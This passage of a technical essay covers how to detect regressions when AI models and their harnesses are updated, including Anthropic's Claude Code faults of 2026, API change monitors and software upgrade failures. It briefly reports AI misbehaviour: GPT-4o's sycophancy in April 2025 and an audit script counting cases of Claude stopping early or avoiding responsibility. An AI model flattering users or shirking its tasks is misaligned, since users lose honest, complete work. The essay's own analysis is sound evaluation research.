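where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same settings, and also a three-point difference, in its own example for language models. For the airline, the answer is about 2,900 questions per version. With 500 per version, the test would detect the drop only about one time in five.

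The airline needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Suppose only the old version is right on 6% of all the questions, and only the new version is right on 3%. Accuracy still drops by three points, but the 91% of questions on which the versions agree no longer add noise, so about 780 questions are enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one model usually agree more often than two different models do, so the reduction should be larger for an update.

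On 780 questions, the airline would expect about 47 losses and 23 gains. If the versions were equally good, each of these 70 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of 47 or more losses would be about 0.3%. This calculation is McNemar's test (1947). In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) at Amazon adapted it to check whether a faster or smaller version of a model is worse than the original.

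When an unchanged Llama model ran twice on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the serving engine, GPU type or number of GPUs switched 2.4% to 2.8%. The gains and losses roughly balanced, so the test correctly flagged no regression. The number of switched answers alone would be a poor guide to quality, because two compressed versions of the model each switched about 9% of answers but only one was significantly less accurate.

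The test also flagged a drop of 0.3 points in a larger Llama model on 20,282 questions. That is close to the smallest drop it can detect, and by my calculation it would miss one that size about a third of the time. Kübler and colleagues also raise an alarm if the p-value from any of three variants of the test is below 5%, which could push the false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

The more behaviours a team checks separately, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if nothing has changed. The team can require stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more real regressions.

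Testers can get more information from the same budget. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a model's varying answers to one question typically add more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question makes smaller differences detectable. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose result never changes. They ran a model ten times on a large benchmark with some randomness added, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed when they compressed the model. The shorter test is well suited to finding more damage of that kind, but it could miss a new bug that affects only questions the model had always answered correctly.

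### Faults that reach few requests

Operators also watch live measurements, such as the share of requests that lead to a complaint. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of requests, and a fault raises this to 5% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 did at first, the overall complaint rate becomes

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.03%.

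By the formula above, the operator would need about 1.5 million requests from before the fault and as many from after it to detect this rise reliably. Even then, the detected rise might have another cause. For example, a holiday weekend that raises the complaint rate to 1.1% would have three times the fault's effect.

The same fault is easy to find if the operator knows which servers to compare. About 280 requests from the affected servers and 280 from the others are enough to tell a 5% complaint rate from a 1% rate. Operators can therefore gain a lot by recording which configuration served each request and comparing complaint rates between configurations. But they have to choose the right groups to compare, and a fault may depend on something nobody recorded.

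Complaints also come mostly from people who watch the output. One Reddit user, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, pointed out that a drop in quality in an automated pipeline may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Adding tests to a suite doesn't help if none of them create the conditions that trigger the fault. If a fault appears only in long conversations, a suite of 50,000 short ones will miss it just as a suite of 500 would. Adding tests also doesn't help catch behaviour that nobody measures, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025.

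### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is a harness in which Claude reads files, runs commands and edits code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes in this harness and said the API was not affected. Anthropic started investigating in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

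The first change was to the default effort level, which controls how much Claude reasons before it acts. Claude Opus 4.6 had launched in February with high effort, and it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen to some users. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium to reduce delays and help users stay within their usage limits. In its internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks.

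Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The default is now high for most models and even higher for Opus 4.7.

In this case the tests had detected a loss, and Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. An average can understate such a loss for some users. Suppose less reasoning has no effect on 90% of tasks but lowers the success rate on the hardest 10% from 60% to 40%. The average success rate falls by two percentage points, but an engineer who uses the tool only for those hard tasks has a third fewer successes.

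Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had made the change "quietly", but a spokesperson said the public changelog listed it. Anthropic says a message in the program also explained it.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic also caches the processed form of recent conversations, but it clears the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the system had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to make resuming cheaper and faster by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

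Instead, the program deleted Claude's older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless for these sessions, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

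The code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own employees. To catch the bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for an hour, resume it and continue past the first turn, because the code was meant to delete the reasoning on that turn.

Anthropic called these stale sessions a corner case. But the programmer Simon Willison counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's). His habits suggest that the testers' idea of a normal session was too narrow, though one user's habits don't show how common stale sessions are.

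Differences between builds made the bug harder to find, because Anthropic was running an unrelated experiment with message queues on its internal servers. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested the external build. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

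Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code, along with access to the other code it depended on. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. The company is now giving its reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. The test result is encouraging, but it comes from a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

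The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write long answers, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and shipped the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. It said the instruction had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

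Anthropic's post doesn't say whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 80%, a drop of three points would leave 77%, and a relative drop of 3% would leave 77.6%. If each version answered a separate set of questions, detecting the first drop would take about 2,900 questions per version, and detecting the second would take about 4,500. The post also doesn't give the size of the evaluation or say how many others showed no drop. The largest drop among many evaluations is likely to be partly due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all of it because the drop appeared in two models.

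The first two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Someone who noticed more mistakes after returning to an old session could reasonably have blamed the lower effort setting. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but the caching bug continued for another three days, so the first fix could have seemed to fail. The changes also affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

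Anthropic promised that more employees would use the exact public build. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and limit instructions written for one model to that model. It would give changes that might make Claude less intelligent longer trial periods and roll them out gradually. These measures address the obstacles Anthropic identified, but the company gave no figures for how small a drop the new tests can detect. In LeadDev, Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre welcomed the account but pointed out that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

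### What one team's session logs showed

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, posted an independent audit on GitHub. It covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of Claude's reasoning. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports the same counts, gives detailed results and says Claude produced the analysis from the user's data.

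| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The text also estimates that the median length of Claude's reasoning had fallen 67% by late February. It links the decline in quality to an update that hid this reasoning from users between 5 and 12 March.

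Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, rejected that link. He said the update changed only the display, and that this change was why the saved files lacked the reasoning. But he named two other changes that would have affected how much Claude reasoned: a mode introduced on 9 February in which the model decides how long to think, and the lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March.

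Anthropic's account supports the claims that Claude Code got worse and that its default effort fell in early March, but not the claim that hiding the reasoning caused the decline. The three faults Anthropic listed can't explain the February decline, because the first began in March. The new thinking mode is a plausible cause of that decline, but Anthropic didn't list it as a fault.

Some of the audit's evidence is weak. One often-quoted figure comes from a script that detected when Claude stopped early or avoided responsibility. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that. But its author wrote each rule in response to a specific incident, so the script was bound to find more of this behaviour in the period that inspired it. The user was also running many more sessions at once in March, on more projects, and the mix of tasks may have changed. The logs end on 1 April,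 so they can't show whether Claude began reading more files again after the fixes of 7 and 10 April, which would have been much stronger evidence about the cause.

Even so, the number of files read per edit is a useful measurement. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether the code is correct, and it can change well before users agree that something is wrong. Laurenzo's team had the data because Claude Code saves its sessions on the user's computer.

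### Detecting changes from outside

Most customers of a language model see only its answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in the second half of 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that the company denied making significant changes to its models after release.

In the best-known attempt to measure such changes, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. They reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the newer version had often just put formatting marks around its code. These marks stopped the code from running as submitted, whether or not the program itself was correct.

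The objection is correct about ability, but a customer whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly would still have had a regression. Anyone repeating a benchmark over time should therefore score the raw and cleaned-up answers separately, to tell a change of format from a loss of skill.

Frequent benchmarking is also expensive for what it reveals. If a model scores 80% on 50 tasks a day, the margin of error on each daily score is about 11 points. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They propose a far cheaper method for APIs that report the probabilities of the most likely tokens:

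1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the reported probabilities.
2. Repeat this several times and average the results for each token, because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests.
3. Do the same later, and calculate the average difference between the old and new values.
4. Shuffle the old and new results together many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

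This method works because most updates to a model slightly shift nearly all its probabilities, so even a prompt unrelated to an update can reveal it. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

A second method needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where a model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied, like the airline's "Yes" and "No", so that at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

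If a prompt has two equally likely answer tokens, three answers to it will all match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on each of five independent prompts is about one in 1,000. A check can therefore give good results with only 15 short requests.

The table compares the methods on small open models that the researchers had deliberately altered. The AUC is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

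| Method | AUC | Cost per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Comparing samples of longer answers | 0.67 | $146 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| The same, at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Tracking token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Tracking tied tokens | 0.90 | $2.20 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 |

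An AUC of 0.9 is less impressive for a monitor that runs every hour, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year. A field test of probability tracking covered 189 real endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for over four months, and counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The providers contacted either didn't reply or declined to give details, so the test's true error rate is unknown.

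The tied-token method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a larger one. Each method has gaps in its coverage. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported token probabilities. The second method found suitable prompts on up to 78% of the endpoints tested, but it had no access to the first token when a provider hid the model's reasoning.

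These monitors can detect that something has changed, but not whether it is a new model, a new chip or a harmless engine upgrade. Other tests check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers tend to be consistent. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 after the initial set-up. The test caught all 155 attempted substitutions and raised no alarm on 16 unchanged endpoints. By the calculation for failure-free trials, these results support a miss rate below about 2%, but only a false-alarm rate below about 17%. False alarms matter because the test also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field, and flagging an endpoint amounts to accusing its provider of not serving the advertised model.

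Honest providers can trigger such alarms too. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that they adjust temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts without documenting the changes. Its test first corrects for shifts that affect all answers, then looks for individual answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the advertised model.

A quantized version of a model is harder to detect than a different model. None of the methods compared in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models it tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model, but only with prompts that allowed many answers. If a tenth of requests went to that version, an auditor would need about 72 prompts to detect it.

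An outside monitor that sent short prompts to Anthropic's API in March and April 2026 would not have detected any of the three Claude Code faults, because they were in the harness. One of them also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. To catch such faults, a customer would have to test Claude Code itself in sessions like the ones the customer normally runs, or keep logs as Laurenzo's team did.

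## When a part of a running system can be safely replaced

The faults in Claude Code were in the new versions, so a good enough test could have found them in advance. An update can also fail when the old and new versions are both correct. In *live modification*, engineers replace or reconfigure part of a system while it keeps serving requests. Some requests are half finished when the switch happens, so they get one reply from the old version and the next from the new one. Testing each version alone doesn't cover this combination.

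An example from *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, by Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, applies to the airline's website with little change. A passenger asks for a refund. The website gets a security token from the login service and passes it to the refund service. The refund service sends the token back to the login service to be checked, then works with the database for a while. The airline wants to replace the login service with a version that uses stronger encryption. Each version can check its own tokens, but the new one can't read the old one's. If the airline makes the switch after the token is issued but before it is checked, the check fails and the passenger gets an error.

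### Three rules for choosing the moment

The login service is also idle between the two calls, so waiting until it is idle isn't enough. In 1990 Kramer and Magee proposed a stricter condition, *quiescence*, in which a component is idle and no unfinished work elsewhere will call on it. Their method uses a fixed map of which components can call which. It stops every component that could call the login service, directly or through others, from starting new work, then waits for the work in progress to end. This is safe but slow, because the map shows that the refund service can call the login service but not whether any calls remain in the current request, so the update waits for the whole request to finish.

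Vandewoude and colleagues proposed *tranquillity* in 2007 to shorten the wait. A component is tranquil when it is idle and each caller's current task has either finished with it or not yet used it. Between the two calls, the website has finished with the login service and the refund service hasn't used it yet, so the login service is tranquil. The update goes ahead, and the check fails. Vandewoude and colleagues assumed that a call made by one component on behalf of another can use any version, which they thought reasonable for systems built from reusable parts. This assumption fails for the token because one caller obtains it and another has it checked.

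Baresi and colleagues propose a condition called *version consistency*, which treats the passenger's request and every call it triggers, directly or indirectly, as one transaction. Let ext(*T*) be the set containing a transaction *T* and all its direct and indirect sub-transactions. The update is version consistent if the component is idle and no ext(*T*) contains both a member that runs on the old version and one that runs on the new. The airline can therefore replace the login service before a request's first call to it or after the last, but not in between.

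Some invented timings show what each rule costs. Suppose the request takes ten seconds. The login service issues the token between seconds 1 and 2 and checks it between seconds 4 and 5, and the database work lasts until second 10. If this is the only request in the system, the update waits as follows:

| Airline asks for the update at | Quiescence | Tranquillity | Version consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
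| 0.5 s, before the first call | 9.5 s | No wait | No wait |
| 1.5 s, during the first call | 8.5 s | 0.5 s, but the check then fails | 3.5 s |
| 3 s, between the calls | 7 s | No wait, but the check then fails | 2 s |
| 6 s, after the second call | 4 s | No wait | No wait |

On a busy website, requests overlap, so there may never be a moment when a component can be safely replaced for all of them. Baresi and colleagues compare three options. The operator can wait, hold back requests that haven't used the component yet, or run both versions and send each request to the one it has already used. The last idea appears in an older patent, *Method and apparatus for introducing program changes in program-controlled systems*, which describes a numbering scheme that keeps processes started before a change on the old version of a function and gives later ones the new version.

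Baresi and colleagues tested the rules on a travel-booking application with 14 components, where a request normally takes about three seconds. When new requests arrived every 150 milliseconds on average, quiescence delayed some requests by up to three seconds. Under version consistency, replacing a currency converter that requests use only early on caused almost no delay. A trip-booking component that requests call repeatedly was harder to replace. Holding back requests delayed some by up to two seconds, while running both versions kept delays under half a second. Waiting alone produced no safe moment within 30 seconds.

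With tranquillity, the chance of an inconsistent update to this application was between 5% and 10%, depending on the workload. Version consistency avoids inconsistent updates, but it requires tracking what each request has used and might still use. Replacing the trip-booking component under the heaviest load took about 750 management messages with both versions running, compared with 12 for quiescence. For one component under heavy load, holding back requests caused 20% to 30% more delay per affected request than quiescence. Running both versions was usually the best choice if the operator had the capacity to run both.

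### What no algorithm can decide

All three rules are general precautions. A tool that could examine two programs and determine exactly when a switch is safe would be better, but Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) proved in *A formal framework for on-line software version change* that no such tool can work in every case. They call a change valid if the running program is certain to reach, in finite time, a state that the new version could have reached by itself. No algorithm can decide whether a change is valid for every pair of programs, every state at the moment of the switch and every way of converting that state.

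Baresi and colleagues prove a related result for a component that is idle, with an old and a new version that are each correct when the system restarts with them. Their proof uses a function *f* that calls another function, *g*, twice:

*f* = *g*(*g*(2)), and *f* must return 0.

The old *g* always returns 0. The new version, *g*′, returns 1 for the input 2 and 0 for the input 1. For any other input it first runs some program *h* and then returns 0. The result depends on when the switch happens:

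- With the old version throughout, *g*(*g*(2)) = *g*(0) = 0.
- With the new version throughout, *g*′(*g*′(2)) = *g*′(1) = 0.
- With a switch between the calls, *g*′(*g*(2)) = *g*′(0), which runs *h*.

The update is correct in the last case only if *h* eventually finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. So no algorithm can tell, for every update, whether it is correct.

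Engineers don't need a perfect test. Version consistency doesn't examine *h* and simply forbids the switch between the two calls. It sometimes forbids a harmless switch, but it never permits a harmful one as long as its assumptions hold. Engineers can also prove that a particular update is safe, but they can't expect a tool to do this for every update.

### State transfer and the mixed-version period

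A component with memory also has to pass its state to its replacement. Engineers write a *state transfer* function, which takes the old version's state and returns the new version's starting state. Suppose the login service records how much longer each passenger can stay logged in. The old version counts in minutes and the new one in seconds, so the function must multiply by 60. If an engineer forgets this, a passenger with 30 minutes left will have 30 seconds. A test that starts the new version with no passengers logged in won't reveal the mistake. *Using Runtime State Analysis to Decide Applicability of Dynamic Software Updates* (2017) describes handwritten transfer functions as the state of the art and writing them as tedious.

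The three rules also assume that the switch is instantaneous. On a large service, operators can either stop everything and restart it with the new version (a full-stop upgrade) or replace a few machines at a time while the others keep serving (a rolling update). A rolling update creates a *mixed-version period*, in which old and new versions run side by side and exchange data. For the combined firmware and driver releases that Vashishtha describes, this period lasts about two weeks.

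If a share *q* of the machines has the new version, and each call goes to a random machine, a request that makes *k* calls encounters both versions with probability

1 − *q*ᵏ − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If a request makes two calls, the chance that they reach different versions is 50% when the rollout is halfway through, and it averages one third over a steady rollout. For ten calls, the chance that they don't all reach the same version averages 82%. The airline can avoid this problem by keeping each request on one version, but the new version will still have to read whatever the old version has written to disk.

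### Upgrade failures in practice

The most detailed evidence on such failures comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*. They studied 123 failures that occurred only because of an upgrade, excluding faults that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version. They took the cases from the public issue trackers of eight open-source systems that store or process data on many machines, such as the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. They searched resolved bug reports for the word "upgrade", drew cases at random from each system in rounds, and removed those that were not upgrade failures. At least two people examined each failure.

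| Cause | Share of the 123 failures |
|---|---|
| The two versions interpret shared data differently | 63% |
| The upgrade procedure interferes with normal operation | 33% |
| An old setting no longer works | 3% |
| A software library no longer fits | 2% |

In the largest group, about 60% of the failures involved stored data and 40% involved messages between machines. HDFS, for example, saved each storage device's type as a position in a list. When developers inserted a new type in the middle of the list, every later type moved by one position, so the old and new versions read the same number as different device types. In Mesos, another system, the new version required an ID in every saved checkpoint of the program's state, but the old version had never written one, so the upgrade brought down every worker machine.

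In another HDFS failure, an upgrade interfered with normal operation. A program was writing data to two machines when the second one restarted for its upgrade. The program waited 30 seconds, which is enough for an ordinary restart but usually not for an upgrade, then marked the machine as permanently bad. If no other machine was available, new data existed in only one copy.

Upgrade failures were unusually severe. Zhang and colleagues classed 67% of them as catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In an earlier study, 24% of failures in general were catastrophic. The whole cluster went down in 28% of the upgrade failures. In systems that use the priority label "Blocker", developers gave it to 38% of upgrade failures and 10% of other bugs. Of the 112 cases with enough information, 63% were discovered only after the new version's release.

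These percentages describe reported failures and don't show how often upgrades fail. Of the 123 cases, 82 came from two systems, Cassandra and HDFS. For the years before 2018, the researchers searched only the titles of reports, and people may be more likely to put "upgrade" in the title when the upgrade went badly wrong. The 24% figure also comes from a partly different set of systems. Still, the gap in severity is large, and it also appears in the developers' priority ratings.

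Most of these failures would have been easy to reproduce. Three machines were enough for all of them, close to 90% didn't depend on timing, and more than 80% occurred between consecutive versions. Half appeared when the systems' ordinary stress tests were run across an upgrade with default settings. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, DUPTester, that automatically runs existing tests across upgrades. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, 14 of which crashed the upgraded machine. But it triggered only five of 15 known failures from their study, because it can only use tests that developers have already written.

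A second tool, DUPChecker, compares the declared data formats of two versions without running either. It found 878 incompatibilities in seven systems, and the developers of two of the systems, HBase and Impala, confirmed all the reports they received. An incompatibility causes a failure only if the system uses the data in question, so some of the 878 may never cause one.

*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) generates new upgrade tests instead of reusing old ones. Random testing usually relies on running huge numbers of quick tests, but one upgrade can take minutes. UpFuzz therefore monitors what the old version writes to disk and prioritizes tests that produce unusual data in a format that has changed. This helps with bugs such as a known one in Cassandra, whose trigger a test designer would be unlikely to think of. After an upgrade, a request for one row of a table returned two, but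 only if someone had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block.

UpFuzz found 15 previously unknown format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data. Developers have confirmed eight of the 15. Users had been reporting about one such bug a year, so many more probably go unnoticed. Han and colleagues attribute two major outages to the same kind of mismatch. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 crashed 8.5 million machines, and a Google Cloud outage in June 2025 affected 1.4 million users.

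An earlier paper, Dumitras and Narasimhan's *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (2009), instead found that errors in the upgrade procedure, such as broken dependencies, were the leading cause of failure. The results don't contradict each other, because Dumitras and Narasimhan studied enterprise systems and focused on mistakes people make when carrying out upgrades, whereas Zhang and colleagues collected software bugs. Many of the broken dependencies were hidden. For example, someone at the airline might have written an undocumented monthly report that reads the login service's database directly, and the report would stop working when the upgrade renamed a column.

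Dumitras and Narasimhan argue that rolling updates are vulnerable to such errors because they aren't *atomic*. An atomic update happens either completely or not at all. Their system, Imago, builds the new version on separate machines, leaves the old one untouched, and switches over in one step. When they deliberately introduced faults, Imago was more reliable than methods that mix versions. But it needs a second set of machines, which is expensive for a service that runs on scarce AI chips.

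Upgrade failures are rare among all failures but common among serious ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a random sample of 198 failures in distributed systems, only seven of which were upgrade failures, and a study of 597 cloud outages, 16% of which involved a hardware or software upgrade. Google counts all changes, including ones that introduce an ordinary bug or a bad setting, and gets a much higher share. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of reports from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37% of outages to new program versions and 31% to new configurations.

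Both figures predate the era of large language models, and neither measures the risk of a single change. If a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and has 100 outages, 70 of them caused by changes, only 0.7% of its changes led to an outage.

### Swapping weights in the middle of an answer

A language model takes many steps to write an answer, so an update can change its weights partway through. To choose the next token, the model computes a *query* from the current token and compares it with a *key* for every earlier token. The better the match, the more that token's *value*, a third set of numbers, contributes to the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as long as the weights do, so the serving engine stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them at every step. If the weights change partway through an answer and the engine keeps the cache, the model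 compares queries from the new weights with keys from the old ones.

An invented example with one number per token shows how this can go wrong. The current token has the number 1, and the two earlier tokens, "Friday" and "free", have 1 and 0. The old model multiplies a token's number by 1 to get its query and by 2 to get its key. The new model multiplies by 2 for the query and by 1 for the key. An earlier token's score is its key times the current token's query, and its share of attention is proportional to *e* raised to that score. In both models, "Friday" scores 2, "free" scores 0, and "Friday" gets 88% of the attention. Although the two models agree completely, combining new queries with old keys raises the score of "Friday" to 4 and its share of attention to 98%.

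Developers mix versions like this on purpose when they generate answers, called rollouts, for reinforcement learning. Traditional systems wait for the slowest rollout in a batch before updating the weights. If four chips each generate one rollout, and these take 1, 2, 3 and 10 minutes, the chips are busy for only 16 of their 40 combined minutes. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the alternative, *in-flight weight updates*. Whenever a new version is ready, the system briefly interrupts generation, loads the new weights and continues the same rollouts. A new rollout starts when one finishes, so the chips stay busy, and a long rollout can contain text from several versions.

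*PipelineRL* (2025) compared the token probabilities behind mixed rollouts with those of the newest weights, starting from three different checkpoints. It used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Mixed rollouts stayed close to the newest weights, and closer than the rollouts in conventional training, which are generated entirely with old weights. This is expected, because at least the last part of a mixed rollout comes from recent weights. Keeping the old cache produced only slightly more divergence than recomputing it.

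Developers have since made different choices about the cache. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps it after every update. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that work over many turns. A turn in progress keeps its old cache, and at the start of the next turn the system recomputes the earlier context with the current weights. The recomputation still sends each token to the same specialised parts of the network that the old version chose.

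Training systems can also limit the mixture or correct for it. Motif 3's developers allow rollouts to be at most one training step old. They also weight each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and keep this weight between 0.2 and 5. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 90% would get a weight of 9, which the limit reduces to 5. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also allows an age limit, but its developers did not set one in their own run.

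These results don't show that a chatbot can safely change models halfway through an answer. Successive versions in training are often a single step apart, while two public releases can differ by months of training. If the new model has a different number of layers, it can't use the old cache. A low KL divergence shows only that the probabilities are similar, so the answer could still be wrong. A training run also averages over many rollouts and can give the doubtful ones less weight, but a chatbot user sees only one answer.

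### Draining, restarting or tolerating the mixture

An operator who wants to put new weights into service has four main options for an answer in progress:

| Option | Cost | What remains of the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Drain: finish the answer on the old weights | Old weights stay in service until the last answer ends | The whole answer |
| Restart the answer on the new weights | Loses the work done so far | Nothing |
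| Swap the weights and recompute the cache | One pass over the text so far | The text already written |
| Swap the weights and keep the cache | A brief pause | The text already written and its keys and values |

Only the first two are version consistent. Recomputing the cache removes the mismatch between queries and keys, but the new model still has to continue a text that another model began, and that text may follow a plan that the new model wouldn't have produced. An engine that stores the processed system prompt and reuses it for many users also has to discard that copy. Otherwise, even answers that begin after the swap will mix versions.

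For ordinary chat, the operator can drain a machine by sending it no new questions and letting it finish its current answers, then load the new weights. Draining is quick. If an answer has reached 6,000 of its 10,000 tokens and the engine produces 50 tokens a second, draining takes another 80 seconds, while a restart throws away two minutes of work. Other machines have to take over the traffic in the meantime, and the service still runs a mix of old and new versions during the update, but each answer comes from only one version.

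Agents make draining much slower. If sessions last up to eight hours and a new checkpoint arrives every five hours, which is Cursor's fastest pace, an operator that drains every session could have three versions in service at once. Restarting a session is risky because the agent may already have taken actions that a restart doesn't undo. If it has paid a refund, it may pay it again after restarting, unless the harness keeps a record of completed actions.

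The length of the wait also depends on what counts as one transaction. If it is a single answer, the operator can safely switch models during the pause before the user's next message. If it is the whole conversation, that pause resembles the gap between the two calls to the login service, because the next answer will build on what the old model wrote. Version consistency would then require keeping the old model until the conversation ends. But Baresi and colleagues assume that every transaction ends within a bounded time, and chatbot conversations have no such limit. An operator can't keep every old model running for users who, like Simon Willison, leave many old sessions open, so a new model eventually has to take over conversations that an old one began. Prompts and search indexes made for the old model may not suit the new one.

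## Which connected components break when a model or data store is replaced

When an operator replaces a model, most of the components around it stay. The airline's assistant keeps its prompts, its document index, the program that reads its answers and the staff who check them. People adjusted all of these to the old model, usually without recording which of its properties they relied on. Other components may belong to undeclared consumers, whom the operator doesn't know about.

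### Backward compatibility and negative flips

In ordinary software, a new version is *backward compatible* if everything that worked with the old version still works. A learned model has no complete specification to check against, so researchers compare its old and new versions case by case. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A new version with no negative flips is fully backward compatible, at least on the cases tested.

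Suppose the airline gives the same 1,000 questions to both versions of its assistant. The old version answers 900 correctly. The new version gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 60 that the old version missed, so it answers 900 − 40 + 60 = 920 correctly. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but half of the new version's 80 mistakes are on questions that the old version answered correctly. Some researchers divide these 40 mistakes by all 1,000 questions, for a negative flip rate of 4%. Others divide by the 900 that the old version got right, for a rate of 4.4%.

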